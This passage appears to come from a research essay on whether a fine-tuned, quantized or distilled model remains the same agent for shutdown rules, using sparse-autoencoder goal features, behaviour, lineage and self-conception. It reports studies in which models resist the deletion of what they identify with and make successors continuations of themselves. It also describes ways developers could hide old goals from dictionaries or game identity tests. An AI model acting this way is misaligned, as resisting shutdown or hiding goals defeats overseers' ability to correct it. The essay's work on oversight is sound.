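*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, offers some reassurance. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing some of the stable latents damaged reconstruction and text prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The most influential features are therefore probably repeatable. But the unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so they could include features for a goal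 that rarely comes into play, such as resisting oversight.

In the same experiments, under 1 per cent of the latents in L1 dictionaries were unstable, compared with about 10 per cent with BatchTopK, but the L1 dictionaries explained less of the variance. SAEs with a learned activation threshold for each latent were a reasonable compromise, with 3 to 5 per cent unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and reports that aligning them during training improves agreement between seeds.

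Dictionaries from separate training runs can also agree closely because they shared a starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a Google model for images and text, with a new seed and data order. On average, 84 per cent of the latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the latent in the same position in the first dictionary. Independent random starts would have shuffled the positions, so both runs probably began from the same dictionary. A shared start would make an identity score easier to repeat, but every run could miss the same goal.

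The choice of layer and training text can also change the list. A regulator could fix the method in advance, train dictionaries with several seeds on several layers, and treat the case as undecided if the dictionaries lead to different verdicts.

A fixed cut-off for the list would also make the score harder to verify. He et al. show that claims take a lot of data to verify when a measure selects things by one quantity and reports another. Step one would do this if it listed only the features that change at least 4 per cent of the original's choices. Tern's feature for admitting mistakes is exactly at that limit, so a slightly lower measurement would drop it and raise the score from 0.81 to 0.88. Halving a model's distance from such a cut-off roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which side it is on. Including every measured feature, however small its weight, avoids this jump,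 but applying the pass threshold still requires enough data. When He et al. estimated similar quantities from only 100 prompts, they accepted false claims near the threshold 38 per cent of the time.

### The goal might be in the error

The dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained, and a goal could be in that part. This is a concern even when the unexplained part is small, because variance is a poor guide to influence. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, built from directions that affect later words, and a remainder. The small component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90 per cent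 of the variance and still miss the part that most influences the model's answers.

Researchers can at least measure how much is at stake. They remove the error from the original's activations and record the share of its choices, w, that change. If S is the score for the known features, the true score is somewhere between

(1 − w) × S and (1 − w) × S + w.

The lower figure applies if fine-tuning destroyed everything in the error, and the upper one applies if it preserved everything. For Tern-2, with S at 0.81 and w at 0.2, the range is 0.65 to 0.85. The threshold is inside that range, so the result is undecided. Tern-2 would pass for certain only if w were below about 0.07. The calculation is cautious because removing the error also gives the later layers unusual input, which alone may change choices.

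Researchers could also insert the fine-tuned model's error into the original's activations. If the original's choices shift towards the fine-tuned model's, the error contains part of the change. If they don't shift, that is some evidence that the error contains none of the change, at least on the prompts tested.

### Training for the verdict

Once a verdict on whether two models are the same agent has legal consequences, developers have a reason to influence it. A company facing a shutdown order wants its model to count as a new agent, and one with a safety approval wants its next version to count as the old agent. There seem to be no published experiments on training a model to change an identity score, but Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoors to evade particular detection methods, which suggests that developers might be able to train models to evade an identity test too.

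A developer might train the model to represent an old goal in a form the dictionary doesn't capture, or to keep the old features active while a different mechanism controls its decisions. The conditions on effect and override should detect the second trick, but only on inputs where the new mechanism operates.

Developers can get a "different" verdict without training against the test. If a harmless fine-tune has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold through measurement error, a company that makes 20 independent attempts and submits only the lowest score has a 64 per cent chance of getting that verdict.

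Regulators could make this harder by running the tests themselves, with prompts and dictionaries that the developer hasn't seen, and by requiring a record of every attempt. But a developer that sees the result of each submission can still gradually learn how to pass.

### Quantized and distilled copies

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A quantized copy keeps the original's layers, activation size and tokenizer, so researchers can pair the two models' activations token by token and apply an SAE trained on the original directly to the copy. Rounding the weights should leave most goal features close to where they were, but researchers would have to check this, particularly after heavy compression.

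Distillation trains a student model, often a much smaller one, to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the student's activations have fewer dimensions than the teacher's, researchers need a cross-architecture crosscoder to match features and a separate reading of each model to check when those features are active. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* trained on 100 million matched pairs of activations and had to align the text separately because the models' tokenizers split it differently.

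It is also unclear whether a distilled student model descends from its teacher, since it may inherit none of the teacher's weights. For a shutdown rule, distillation should count as descent, because otherwise a developer could evade a shutdown order by training a copy on the old model's answers. Subliminal learning shows that a model's outputs can pass on its preferences.

### Judging by behaviour

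Supporters of behavioural tests can argue that users depend on what an agent does, whatever happens inside it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a set tolerance over a chosen period. Their tests measure whether the agent is recognisable, remembers earlier information, answers consistently, keeps its goals across sessions and recovers after a disturbance. These tests work on models available only through a chat interface.

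*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) compares an agent with a written "identity contract" covering its name, origins, mission, values and the rules for changing them. An agent can therefore change with proper authority and remain the same agent. The goal-based criterion has no such rules, so it would count an authorised correction of a harmful goal as a loss of identity.

Behavioural results can depend on the question and the grader, much as internal results depend on the dictionary. Zhao and Zhao's agents named their direct predecessor in all 48 answers when asked for it, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe themselves and where they came from. When another language model graded the same answers, the average score changed by 12.5 percentage points.

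*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, from November 2026, tests whether an agent behaves the same when its operator replaces the underlying model. The study switched among three open models while keeping the agent's persona, memories and rules fixed. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, the agent had to decide whether to follow a rule, usually under pressure to break it. With the standard files, it complied 97.1 per cent of the time on Gemma, 94.5 per cent on DeepSeek and 93.8 per cent on GLM. Gemma differed from the other two by more than the variation between repeated runs, while DeepSeek and GLM did not differ significantly. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek only just reached significance, without correction for multiple comparisons. The agent promised strong compliance in every run on all three models, so asking it would not have revealed these differences.

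On this measure, an agent moved from GLM to DeepSeek is still the same agent. That makes sense to an operator who wants uninterrupted service, but it would be a strange basis for a shutdown order, because separate companies trained the two models.

Behaviour can also fail to distinguish two mechanisms. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of input–output tests at that delay could tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

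### Judging by weights or lineage

A rule based on exact weights is the simplest to apply, since a regulator can compare two files. But any fine-tuning or quantization makes a new agent under this rule. A developer could even make one by reordering a network's neurons, which changes the file without changing any output.

Lineage is more practical because a regulator needs only records of which model came from which, not a dictionary, a set of prompts or a theory of goals. Philosophers of biology have defended a similar view, that a species is one individual extended through time and its members belong to it by descent rather than resemblance. Lineage also suits what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human. If a company must answer for every descendant of its model, nobody has to decide whether the descendants share the original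 model's goals.

A drawback of judging identity by descent is that a model's descendant stays under the shutdown order however much its aims have changed, unless the rule allows exceptions. Descent is also a poor guide when a penalty has to affect what a particular agent wants, since copies of one model may compete with each other.

### Judging by what the model takes itself to be

A model's self-conception may affect which changes it resists. Hao and Ho tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026). They fine-tuned each of five open models separately on five views of what the model is: its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The training data for each view was 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and when it ends, with no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The 25 fine-tuned models then made hypothetical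 choices, such as whether to approve the deletion of their own weights.

| What the model identifies with | Rise in rejecting the end of that thing | Calls an identical deployment itself | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
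| Goal | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No added self-conception | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |

The models mostly protected whatever they identified with rather than resisting change in general. When they could configure a successor, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of answers, compared with 4 per cent for the original models. An overseer would want to know about these tendencies before replacing a model.

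These were forced choices in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version with only one seed. Some baselines are also weak. For example, the original gpt-oss-120b gave a decision in only 9 of 64 answers about replacing its parameters.

Hao and Ho study the effects of self-conception and don't propose it as a legal test. It would make a poor one, because a developer could change the result with 1,200 dialogues and 150 training steps. The original models also almost never treated an identical deployment as themselves, so an order based on self-conception wouldn't cover even an exact copy.

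### Three cases under four criteria

The table applies each criterion to three invented cases. In one, fine-tuning makes a model's answers shorter and more formal. In another, training on bad car maintenance advice makes the model pursue harmful goals in other areas too. In the last, a smaller model is trained on the original model's answers.

| Criterion | Style fine-tune | Narrow fine-tune that alters aims | Distilled copy |
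|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved goals inside the network | Same | Different if the old goals no longer guide choices; a presence test alone gives "same" | Undecided until a cross-architecture comparison |
| Behaviour | Same if tests score decisions, different if they score wording | Different if the tests reach the new behaviour | Same if it imitates the original closely |
| Weights or lineage | Weights: different. Lineage: same | Weights: different. Lineage: same only if distillation counts as descent |
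| Self-conception | Same if the model identifies with its goal, different if with its weights | Different on either view, but the same if it identifies with its family | Same if it identifies with a goal it has kept, different if with its weights |

The narrow fine-tune is the best argument for looking at goals. Tracing lineage doesn't detect the change, comparing exact weights doesn't distinguish it from a change of style, and behavioural tests catch it only if they include the right questions. The goal-based criterion is weakest for the distilled copy, because the comparison is hardest there and the dispute about descent has to be settled first.

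### Flagging a change is easier than certifying sameness

The evidence supports sending a fine-tuned model for review when its score is low. A reviewer can look at the features that failed, steer them and read the answers on which the two models diverge. A false alarm then takes some time to review but doesn't decide the case. Researchers can also test a narrow claim, for example that a goal the developer says it removed still affects the model's choices. He et al. intervened on language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of 223 specific claims about their mechanisms.

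A certificate that two models are the same agent would have to cover far more, including that nothing new overrides the old goals on any input. If two versions of Tern-2 differ only in how they respond to a trigger that no test includes, repeating the tests can't distinguish them. He et al. prove more generally that if an experiment can't distinguish a case where a claim is true from one where it is false, no valid procedure can assert the claim more often than its permitted error rate, however many trials it runs.

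Certifying that a model is a different agent requires similar caution. The score could be low because training removed the old goal or because the dictionary missed it in the fine-tuned model. Before releasing a developer from a shutdown order, a regulator should ask for agreement across several dictionaries and for evidence that brief retraining doesn't bring the old goal back.
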